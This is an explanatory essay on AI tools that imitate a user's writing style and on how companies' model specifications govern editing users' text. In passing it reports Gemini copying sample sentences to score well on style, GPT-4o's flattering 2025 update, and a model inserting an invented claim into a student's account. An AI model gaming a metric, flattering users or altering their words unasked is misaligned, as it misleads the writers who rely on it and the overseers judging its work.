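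Most of the apparent success with news didn't come from imitating style, because the software attributed to the journalist 88% of articles by a model that had never seen the journalist's writing. It must have relied on subject, which was possible because the Reuters reporters each covered one beat. Samples of a person's writing clearly improved imitations of their emails, forum posts and blogs, but the imitations were still far from matching the person's own writing. Using ten samples instead of two barely changed the results.

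Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, from November 2026, used models that were current in January. The researchers gave each model three product reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had it write a review of a different kind of product. They picked the 100 reviewers whose style varied least, which should have made the job easier. An imitation succeeded if, measured by a LUAR style embedding, it was as close to the originals as two texts by one author usually are. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% of the time.

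Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences copied word for word from the samples. The same comparison between each person's own reviews found 58 such sentences across all 100 people. Gemini also reused one reviewer's sarcastic sentence about buying a Proctor-Silex, changing the appliance to "the off-brand torture device". A second prompt forbade copying, but Gemini copied almost as much.

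The strongest models of late 2026 might still do better. The study did not include Claude Fable 5.2, which could identify who wrote many anonymous conference reviews and so has evidently learned a great deal about how individuals write.

*Retrieval* chooses the samples automatically. The program stores an embedding of every text the user has written, computes one for the new request and puts the closest matches into the prompt. But when Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the new text instead of at random, the software traced only 36% of emails to the right author, down from 69%, and 22% of blog posts, down from 44%. They suspect that samples on a single topic show too little of the author's range.

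Matching past writing by recipient may work better than matching it by topic. When the clerk writes to her director about a late invoice, her last note to the director is probably a better guide than her last note about an invoice, which may have gone to a friend in accounts.

### A profile of the writer's habits

A program can describe a person's writing samples once and put the description in every prompt, instead of including the samples each time. *Who Owns the Text?*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, tested this with 176 people recruited online. Each participant wrote a business email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time when asked. The order of the tasks varied between participants. Half had first supplied a writing sample, from which GPT-4o extracted five characteristics, such as formality and sentence structure.

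Participants then rated how much each text felt like theirs, on a seven-point scale covering ownership, responsibility and personal connection. The AI-assisted texts scored lower than the unaided email, by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. The style profile raised scores by about 0.43 points, roughly half of that drop. This increase is the most reliable result because the researchers assigned the profile at random. The drop also reflects a comparison between different kinds of document, and people may feel less attached to a proposal whoever writes it.

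When people had a profile, the AI's share of the final text, around 30%, also rose by about five percentage points. The researchers saw this as good news, because people accepted more from the AI and still felt the text was more their own. But the feeling of ownership looked like the least reliable measure when people edited AI drafts of wedding vows and apologies, and nobody compared these cover letters with the writers' unaided style. The study presents the suggestion "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact" as a good match for an applicant with a formal personal statement, but thousands of applicants could have written it.

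### Learning from corrections

Most people who get an unsuitable draft just fix it, and each fix is information about what they wanted. The idea of learning from such fixes with a language model goes back to Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their program, CIPHER, works in a loop:

1. The user asks for a text, and CIPHER looks up the most similar requests from the past.
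2. It merges the preferences it noted on those occasions, for example "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft accordingly.
3. The user edits the draft. CIPHER counts the word pieces inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the count is above a threshold, a language model compares the two versions and writes down the preference that best explains the changes. CIPHER stores this with the request.

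The model never changes, so nobody has to retrain it for each user, and users can read and correct their stored preferences.

The researchers ran the loop for 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of email. When the model did no learning, this user changed about 156 word pieces per email. With the best version of CIPHER, the user changed 42, a reduction of 73%. When the hidden preferences were written into the prompt, the user changed 9. On summaries, CIPHER reduced the changes by 31%.

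Using a single profile for all occasions helped a little with emails, but with summaries it was worse than learning nothing. Edits rose from 241 word pieces per summary to around 300. A single profile can do harm by applying a preference, such as one for emojis, to everything the program writes.

Simulated users have advantages over real ones, such as never getting bored. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of these methods first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. Each person revised ten summaries for children or for busy managers. The simulated users needed fewer edits after a single round of learning. The researchers excluded people who rushed or left the first summary untouched. Among the remaining 30, neither the group whose past edits went into the prompt nor the group without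 learning improved significantly.

A third group, for whom the program kept a running list of preferences, did improve. But it had only eight members, and all of them seem to have deleted sentences without rephrasing much. They may have made fewer edits because the drafts got better or because they got tired. The lists also had gaps. The model correctly recorded that someone had "shortened the summary significantly" but not by how much, and the later summaries were no shorter.

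Another difficulty is that people edit for different reasons. If the clerk changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", she is correcting a fact, and the program shouldn't treat the change as a preference. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that handles email for its user, tells its model to learn only from edits to format and style, such as replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks", and to ignore edits to content. This rule will sometimes discard evidence of style, since someone who always deletes the reason from her apologies is editing content, but the habit is part of how she writes.

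In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that asks users "Why did you make this change?" when they edit a draft email. It saves the answer with the old wording, the new wording, the recipient and the occasion. On later emails, a button offers the same kind of change. One participant had toned down a draft that praised a supervisor too warmly. The program saved this as a preference for expressing appreciation briefly, which the participant said would have been hard to put into an instruction.

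PersonaMail also asks the user about the recipient before it writes, such as how well they know each other and who has more power. The user can save the answers under a name such as "Familiar Senior Academic Mentors" and reuse them. Weinberg's personal model had no information about the recipient, so it could bring up his religious background in front of a colleague.

Sixteen people compared PersonaMail with the ordinary routine of prompting Gemini and editing in Gmail. They rated the first drafts 5.81 out of 7 with PersonaMail and 4.31 without it. The first email took longer to set up, but by the second and third, total writing time was down to about nine minutes from more than fifteen, and a third of the revisions reused an earlier fix.

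Everyone used Gemini first, so they were more practised when they reached PersonaMail, and the later emails dealt with situations similar to the first. The better first drafts also probably owe less to learning than to what people told the program at the start. They gave it an average of 11 considerations about the recipient and the situation, compared with fewer than three in their own prompts. Ticking boxes takes less effort than explaining yourself, and in the model by Castro, Gao and Martin, the effort of explaining is why people end up with generic text.

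*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) takes asking further with a writing assistant that decides at each turn whether to draft, ask one short question or treat the document as finished. The assistant also writes down the reply it expects from the user, so it can revise before the user has to complain. But a model writes that expected reply, which may not match what a person would write. When Gröner and Chiou compared summaries revised for children, GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 word pieces and people's averaged 88.

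Questions to users work best when they are about the text on the screen. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people said urgency was their main reason for wanting an AI to draft a message, but their choices depended on how much effort the message would take to write. Assistants designed around people's stated preferences did worse than assistants that ignored them.

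### Training on four emails

All of these methods change only the model's prompt. DITTO, a 2024 method by Shaikh and colleagues, retrains the model itself on fewer than ten texts. It makes up for the shortage of data by assuming that whatever the user wrote is better than whatever the model writes.

DITTO starts with a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on the user's texts. The model then attempts the same writing tasks several times each, and every attempt is ranked below the user's own version. Four emails with ten attempts at each give 40 comparisons, with no extra work from the user. Training on these comparisons makes the model more likely to use the user's wording and less likely to fall back on its own habits. The retrained model makes new attempts, and the process repeats. Some comparisons also rank a later attempt above an earlier one, on the assumption that the model is improving.

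The rule for a single comparison is to reduce

−log σ( α [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here *w* is the user's text, *l* the model's attempt, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the model after its first fine-tuning. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as training raises the probability of the user's text, relative to π₀, by more than it raises that of the model's attempt. The method's win rate in the researchers' tests fell from 70% to 46% when they updated π₀ in every round instead of keeping it fixed.

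In the main test with people, 16 participants each wrote four emails, two for each of two tasks. They then compared emails generated by different methods for two new tasks, without knowing which method produced each email. The figures are the share of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, on a small open model | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same four emails | 55.5% |
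| GPT-4 with the four emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the participant wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no information about the participant | 27.3% |

Many of the participants were doctoral students used to prompting, but the instructions they wrote still did worse than examples of their writing. People seem to be better at showing how they write than at describing it.

One weakness of the test is that participants could start the four emails from a GPT-4 draft, and they typically changed a bit less than half of it. DITTO may therefore have learned what a person prefers when editing GPT-4's drafts, which is useful but different from how that person writes alone. The method also performed worse after more than six rounds, probably because the model had started memorising.

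Retraining has drawbacks that prompting avoids. The company has to keep a separate set of adjustments for each user and, as Gao and colleagues point out, may no longer be able to rely on safety tests of the original model. For example, it might miss the drop in judgment about privacy after harmless fine-tuning.

### Rewarding the style itself

A developer can also skip the comparisons and have a program score each text for style. In this kind of *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several versions, the program scores them, and training makes the above-average versions more likely. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained a separate model this way for each of four classic authors. The reward was a weighted sum of a style score, a content score and a check that the story was long enough. The paper warns that its style score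 may partly reflect shared vocabulary, because the scorer was originally a tool for matching texts by meaning.

Other work tries to separate style from content before training. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) reduces passages from novels to flat statements such as "Forrest said that trouble had already arrived for him." A model that learns to turn these statements back into the original passages has to supply the style, because the statements already contain the facts. *PersRM-R1* (2025), which builds a reward model for an individual, uses a language model to produce close imitations of a text and near-copies with five or six words replaced by synonyms, presumably so that the reward model learns to detect small differences.

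Editing someone's email calls for a different reward from writing a new story, because most of the text should stay as it is. The formula below is an illustration and has not been published or tested:

reward = D × (0.5 M + 0.5 S − U)

D is the share of the requested changes that the model made. M is the share of the writer's claims, including their tone towards the reader, that survive unaltered. U counts the words the model replaced or added without being asked, as a fraction of the draft's length. S measures the match with the writer's past texts, and published figures can set its scale. In the 2026 imitation study, two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart in LUAR's measure and two by different people 0.37. So with *d* as the distance between the output and the writer's past texts,

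S = (0.37 − d) / 0.17, but never above 1 or below 0

Suppose the clerk writes "Kindly do the needful regarding the invoice we recieved on Monday" and asks for the spelling to be fixed. The values of M and S are invented.

| Version | D | M | S | U | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly do the needful regarding the invoice we received on Monday. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The draft, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
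| Please process the invoice we received on Monday. | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Kindly do the needful and oblige regarding the invoice we received on Monday, and revert back at the earliest. | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The last version is a caricature that overuses the clerk's favourite phrases. The limit on S and the penalty U are meant to prevent this. Without the limit, a caricature at a distance of 0.15 would get an S of 1.3. Without U as well, it would score 1.05 and beat the correct edit. D is needed because a model could otherwise get full marks by doing nothing.

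The formula has three weaknesses. A style score for one sentence is mostly noise, and the reviews used to build the scale were about 700 words long, so a developer would have to score many emails together. To compute U, somebody, in practice another language model, has to decide what the request covered, which is easy for "fix the spelling" and nearly impossible for "make this better". If the clerk asks for an email that people in Toronto will understand, replacing "needful" is part of the job, so the style term should be switched off.

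### Caricature, copying and old habits

Profiles encourage caricature because a description keeps a writer's striking features but not how often they appear. "Uses humour" leaves out that the humour comes once a month. CIPHER's stored preferences had a similar problem. Its simulated user wanted movie reviews summarised as direct, concise questions and answers, but by the 199th round CIPHER's note for these read "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The user hadn't asked for whimsy, but CIPHER had been using the word "whimsical" for its summaries of scientific papers, and it probably carried over when the program merged notes from similar requests.

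Gemini's copied sentences are the clearest case of a model scoring well on style without learning the style, and it hadn't been trained on that score. Training on the score would add an incentive to copy. A developer could subtract points for overlap with the samples, but should allow as much overlap as there is between the writer's own texts, because people repeat themselves. Most of the other models in that study reused fewer phrases than the human reviewers did, which is also a failure to sound like them.

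A good imitation of the clerk would also misspell "received". Her old emails can't show whether she would want that, but her reactions to corrections can. If a spelling checker has offered her "received" a dozen times and she has always accepted, the misspelling is a slip. If she has rejected every suggestion to remove "needful", she wants to keep the word. A writing tool usually already has this record and could use it to decide which features of her old texts to learn. For features with no record, it could ask her once.

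Wang and colleagues assume that ordinary people's style stays fairly stable, which is reasonable over a few months. But a student who becomes a solicitor will not want to sound at thirty the way she did at nineteen. A program could give recent texts more weight, for example by halving a text's weight for each year of its age, so that one from three years ago counts an eighth as much as one from today. It should leave out texts that it helped to write, or it will learn from its own output. The more the solicitor relies on the program, the fewer unaided texts she produces, and the older the evidence of her own style becomes.

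Variation within a person's writing at any one time is also a problem. In the 2026 imitation study, most of the models did better with reviewers whose own texts were more alike, even within a group chosen for consistency. How unusual a person's style was made no reliable difference. A personal model will therefore tend to work well for people who write in one manner and poorly for someone like Weinberg, who changes language mid-sentence depending on who is listening. *Who Owns the Text?* suggests letting users choose, for each text, between a "hold my voice" setting that matches their style closely and a looser one for trying out alternatives.

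### How to check a personal model

The simplest check is to hold back some of the user's messages, have the model write them from summaries, and compare the results with the originals. Wang and colleagues have done this on a large scale, though with old collections of texts instead of people using a tool. They split each author's texts at random. Splitting by date, such as training on everything through June and testing on July, would also show whether the model was falling behind as the author's style changed.

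A friend or colleague is the best judge of whether an email sounds like someone, and none of these studies asked one. Shaikh and colleagues came closest by having the writers themselves choose blind between versions, which tests their preferences more than how they sound to others. A colleague could read 20 pairs of emails, each with one real email and one by the model on the same subject, and pick the real one in each pair. Someone who can't tell them apart will get about 10 right, and would get 15 or more by luck only about 2% of the time. The test also needs some pairs in which the model imitates a different person. If the colleague can't pick out the real emails in those pairs either, they don't know the writer's style well enough to judge.

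A tester can easily measure unrequested edits by giving the model drafts with a narrow instruction, such as fixing the spelling, and counting every other change per thousand words. Van Nuenen, and Abdulhai and colleagues, have measured how far general chatbots alter people's texts, but the studies of personal models have not. The test matters more for personal models, since one that has learned to write like the clerk may rewrite her drafts in her own style, adding a "needful" she chose not to use.

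The most common measure is how much users correct the drafts. CIPHER's results depend on it, as does part of the case for PersonaMail. But corrections are only loosely related to satisfaction. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, the correlation between how appropriate people found a draft and how much they changed it was −0.32. A company could learn more from these corrections by turning personalisation off for a random fifth of drafts and comparing how much the same user changes with and without it. She will be about as tired in both cases, so tiredness shouldn't explain the difference. A week later, the company could also show her a few of the emails she sent and ask which sentences she would now remove.

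## What AI companies tell their models to do with a user's text

Most people who want help with a letter use a general chatbot, not a model trained on their own emails. How the chatbot treats the letter depends partly on written instructions from the company that built it. Anthropic calls its instructions for Claude a constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company released it in January 2026 and uses it directly in training, including to rank the model's answers. OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the revision was made because models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

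### How literally to take a request

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so editing the content would be interpreting the request too liberally.

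Other principles in the same list also apply to editing, though Askell and Carlsmith illustrate them with computer code. Claude should respect preferences that people wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. It should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should do it the user's way. A writer's dialect is a similar preference, since few people who ask for help with an essay would think to say that it should stay in Indian English.

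*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI built its revised Model Spec around five values and calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise that possibility, but it must not act as if the user has already changed their mind. By the same reasoning, an editing tool may tell an angry writer that a sentence could backfire, but it may not remove the sentence without telling them.

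### Default tone

The October revision removed most of OpenAI's detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The remaining guidelines are easy to override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that context alone can override a default about tone, whereas only an explicit instruction can override a default about truthfulness. A user's draft is part of the context, so if she pastes in a chatty message, its chattiness should count as a preference even before she asks for anything.

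OpenAI also wants its models to treat past conversations and memories as evidence of what people prefer. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should not overgeneralise, override the details of a request or give away private information, and where possible it should use what it knows without mentioning it. The limit on private information would have spared Weinberg some awkward moments, but using memories without mentioning them wouldn't suit the person in Taheri's interviews who wanted to know which earlier remark an assistant was using.

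Another of the five values, care, pulls towards conventional correctness. Under it, OpenAI wants its models to follow "relevant social and professional norms", and an editor that follows professional norms will tend to replace phrases that look unprofessional to it. Which phrases it should replace depends on which norms are relevant, since "do the needful" is normal professional English in many Indian offices.

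Both companies also let businesses that build products on their models influence how the models behave. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a business's reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification, and OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its limits. A clerk who uses her firm's email tool may therefore get a tone her employer chose.

### Text in someone else's name

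Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift it dislikes. But if a user asks for a thank-you note for a vase she finds ugly, Claude can write that she loves it, because Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions. The rules exempt "performative" assertions, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written on request is one example.

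The two speakers in that definition are Claude and the user. The aunt who sent the vase isn't one of them, and she will take the note as sincere. Askell and Carlsmith write that the honesty principles "say nothing" about whether Claude should help users with tasks that involve deceiving others. They leave that question to the principles on avoiding harm, under which Claude weighs costs and benefits and holds its unrequested output to a higher standard than what the user asked for. A white lie that the user requested would easily pass. It would be much harder to defend an excuse Claude made up for missing the aunt's birthday, or the "impaired driving judgment" that GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, added to a student's account of a car accident.

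These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, but the models don't always do it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of them. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited flattery.

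### "Fix the grammar"

Suppose the clerk pastes in "Respected sir, as we know the vendor have not delivered. Kindly do the needful," and asks Claude to fix the grammar. The companies' principles settle most of this case. A request to improve an essay's flow doesn't cover its content, so a request to fix grammar doesn't either. Claude should change "have" to "has" and leave the rest. Claude's edit swapping a student's "perks" and "cons" would break the rule on any reading, and the tests of grammar edits found enough overreach that users have reason to check.

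The principles don't settle whether dialect grammar counts as a mistake. In African American Vernacular English, "She be working late" means that she regularly works late. Changing it to "She is working late" makes it about tonight. The comparison with programming languages favours leaving the sentence alone, but if it is in a job application, the writer may well have wanted standard grammar when she asked for the fix.

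The rule about bugs offers a solution. The model could correct the slips, keep the dialect, and add one line noting that a reader who doesn't know the dialect may misread the sentence. The writer can then act on that warning, and the model hasn't changed anything without her knowledge.

### "Make this sound professional"

When a user asks for a change of style, keeping all her wording would be too literal, but her intent still limits what the model may change. Suppose a tenant asks for a more professional version of this message to her landlord: "Third time I'm asking. Boiler's dead, kids are freezing, not paying January till it's fixed." A model could return "I would be grateful if you could look into the boiler at your earliest convenience." This sounds professional, but it leaves out the two earlier requests, the children and the threat to withhold rent.

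OpenAI's angry-email example covers this case well. The model may warn the tenant that withholding rent could get her into legal trouble, but it should still write "This is my third request" and "I will withhold January's rent until you have repaired it", because she has decided to withhold the rent and only she should reverse that decision.

It is harder to say whose idea of professionalism applies, since a phrase that is polite in Toronto may be rude in Pune. A signature or an earlier email in the thread could show the model where the reader is. If it has only the draft, it will probably default to American conventions, as GPT-4o did for Indian writers. Whichever country's conventions it follows, it should keep any deference in the draft.

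The request also doesn't specify how much to change. One writer would be happy with three expanded contractions, while another expects a new letter. Even when the writer adds "but keep my voice," models have mostly still removed the small habits that distinguish one writer from another.

### "Reply to this for me"

A colleague writes, "Could you cover my shift on Thursday?" and the user asks the chatbot to answer. Both companies allow a model to draft the reply, but any useful reply has to accept or refuse, and only the user knows which.

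Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants its models to cover all the possibilities when a request is ambiguous, if they can, and to seek clarification as needed. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. So if a user wants a reply to an invitation but hasn't said whether they accept, the model should write one reply that accepts and one that refuses, or ask "Yes or no?" Neither approach works as well if a friend has written "How have you been since the funeral?", because there are too many possible answers to cover and a single question would not give the model enough to work with. An agent that replies without being asked may have nobody to ask.

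Beneteau and colleagues suggest that the design of AI agents that attend meetings on someone's behalf could draw on the experience of people who already speak through a machine. They asked users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) how they prepare for meetings. The interviewees store and rehearse phrases, go over the previous meeting and read the agenda for the next one. After a meeting, they repair what went wrong. One interviewee, J, often finds that a meeting ends while he is still typing, so he follows up with the people who were there.

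Beneteau and colleagues derive rules for AI agents from these habits. People should review what an agent will say before they use it. The agent should tell strangers how it produces its words and flag possible misunderstandings so that the person can follow up. The researchers also say listeners should be able to tell whether an agent is repeating the person's own text, making up something new, or mixing the two.

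The comparison also applies to email. A user who types "no to Thursday, offer Saturday, don't mention the hospital" has prepared in the way AAC users do, and the model only has to put her decisions into sentences. If she types only "reply to this for me," the model will invent whatever the reply needs. The amount of content she supplied is therefore a better guide to whether the reply speaks for her than how well it imitates her style.

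None of the nine people interviewed had used AI to produce their speech, so the interviews show how careful people prepare, not how well an agent could follow them. One interviewee, Jade, wouldn't want an agent at all, "because I want to use my own words".

### The case for polish

When a request leaves the matter open, the best reason for a tool to lean towards standard usage is that other people judge writers by their usage. Several of Beneteau's interviewees had experienced such judgments. People who didn't know how AAC worked talked to Jade like a baby and to Frank like a child. Prepared phrases, which a device speaks much faster than words typed one at a time, made listeners think more highly of the person's abilities. Some of the Black Americans whom Basoah and colleagues interviewed used writing tools on work emails for a similar reason.

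A job applicant can't change a recruiter's prejudices before she applies. If her tool leaves in every phrase that the recruiter will mark down, she loses the interview and the tool's designers are unaffected. Many people also ask chatbots to change such phrases, and having to ask twice is annoying.

These accounts come from the people who were judged, and those from AAC users concern speed and sound as much as wording. They show that a penalty exists, but not how much a single "needful" hurts an applicant's chances. A researcher could measure this by sending recruiters the same application in both versions and telling half of them where the applicant grew up.

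Polish can also hurt the writer, because readers now suspect fluent text of being artificial. The doctoral researcher who avoids "delve" is guarding against this, and the em dashes in Bradford Smith's answers invited the same suspicion. It can also fall on people who used no AI. Kadeem, another of Beneteau's interviewees, said his bank's agents hung up on him because his synthetic voice made them think he was an AI. He can't avoid this by choosing different words, and he expects laws meant to detect AI to make such treatment more common.

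### The case for leaving things alone

Unwanted polish is harder for a writer to notice than missing polish, which she can see at once and ask for again. She may never find out that her wording was changed, since the new version reads well and she has no reason to go through it line by line. Even people trying to make AI drafts sound like themselves left most of the em dashes in.

This difference can outweigh a large majority in favour of polish. Suppose a share *q* of users want polish, and asking again costs them one minute. The others need three minutes to restore their wording if they notice the change, which they do with probability *n*. If they don't notice, it costs them the equivalent of *L* minutes in misunderstandings. The average cost per text is then

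leaving the text alone: q × 1

polishing it: (1 − q) × [n × 3 + (1 − n) × L]

With invented values of 0.9 for *q* and 0.5 for *n*, the two defaults are equally good when *L* is 15 minutes. So even if nine in ten users want polish, the faithful default is better when an unnoticed change does more than 15 minutes' worth of harm. A changed conclusion in a letter to a newspaper would do far more harm than that, while a lost "kindly" in a note to a friend would do less. If users notice nine in ten changes, *L* has to exceed 63 minutes for the faithful default to be better, so polishing by default is much easier to justify in a tool that shows people what it changed.

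The calculation wrongly assumes that everyone who would benefit from polish knows to ask for it. A clerk who has never dealt with Canadians can't know that "do the needful" may confuse them. A tool that leaves the phrase in without telling her also keeps that information from her, though she at least sends the message she wrote. This is another reason for the tool to point out such phrases without replacing them.

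### Marks, two versions or a question

Each way of telling the writer more takes up some of her time. Marking changes works well when there are four, but in a full rewrite nearly every word would be marked, and she would learn nothing from the marks. The tool could mark only the changes that matter, such as altered facts, stronger or weaker claims, and different forms of address, but a model would have to recognise them. The model that turned "more of a hindrance to society than a help" into "serious trade-offs" may not have detected a difference. A second model could compare the texts, but it would also miss some changes.

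Offering a light edit and a polished version side by side doubles the reading, and the writer may pick the smoother one without noticing that it has dropped her threat to withhold the rent. Asking her which she wants takes less reading but interrupts her, and Askell and Carlsmith count unnecessary questions among the faults of an overcautious assistant, at least in simple tasks that Claude carries out on its own. A tool could ask once for each kind of reader she writes to and remember the answer.

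Such questions are a much greater burden for AAC users. Some of Beneteau's interviewees needed up to seven minutes to answer a question. Someone who types 1.7 words a minute with a switch would need about a minute and three quarters to type "keep my wording", or 53 minutes a day for 30 messages. A button would reduce each answer to one selection, but each question would still interrupt the user.

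She could make these choices when nobody is waiting, as Beneteau's interviewees do with their phrases. In one sitting she could decide that messages to friends keep her grammar, that letters to doctors get standard spelling, and that the device never accepts an invitation for her. The device would then follow those rules without asking. Rules like these can't cover everything. As the interviewee Ranchero put it, "How would I know what they'll be telling me?" When something unforeseen comes up, the device should speak exactly what she typed, because that is the only version she doesn't have to check.
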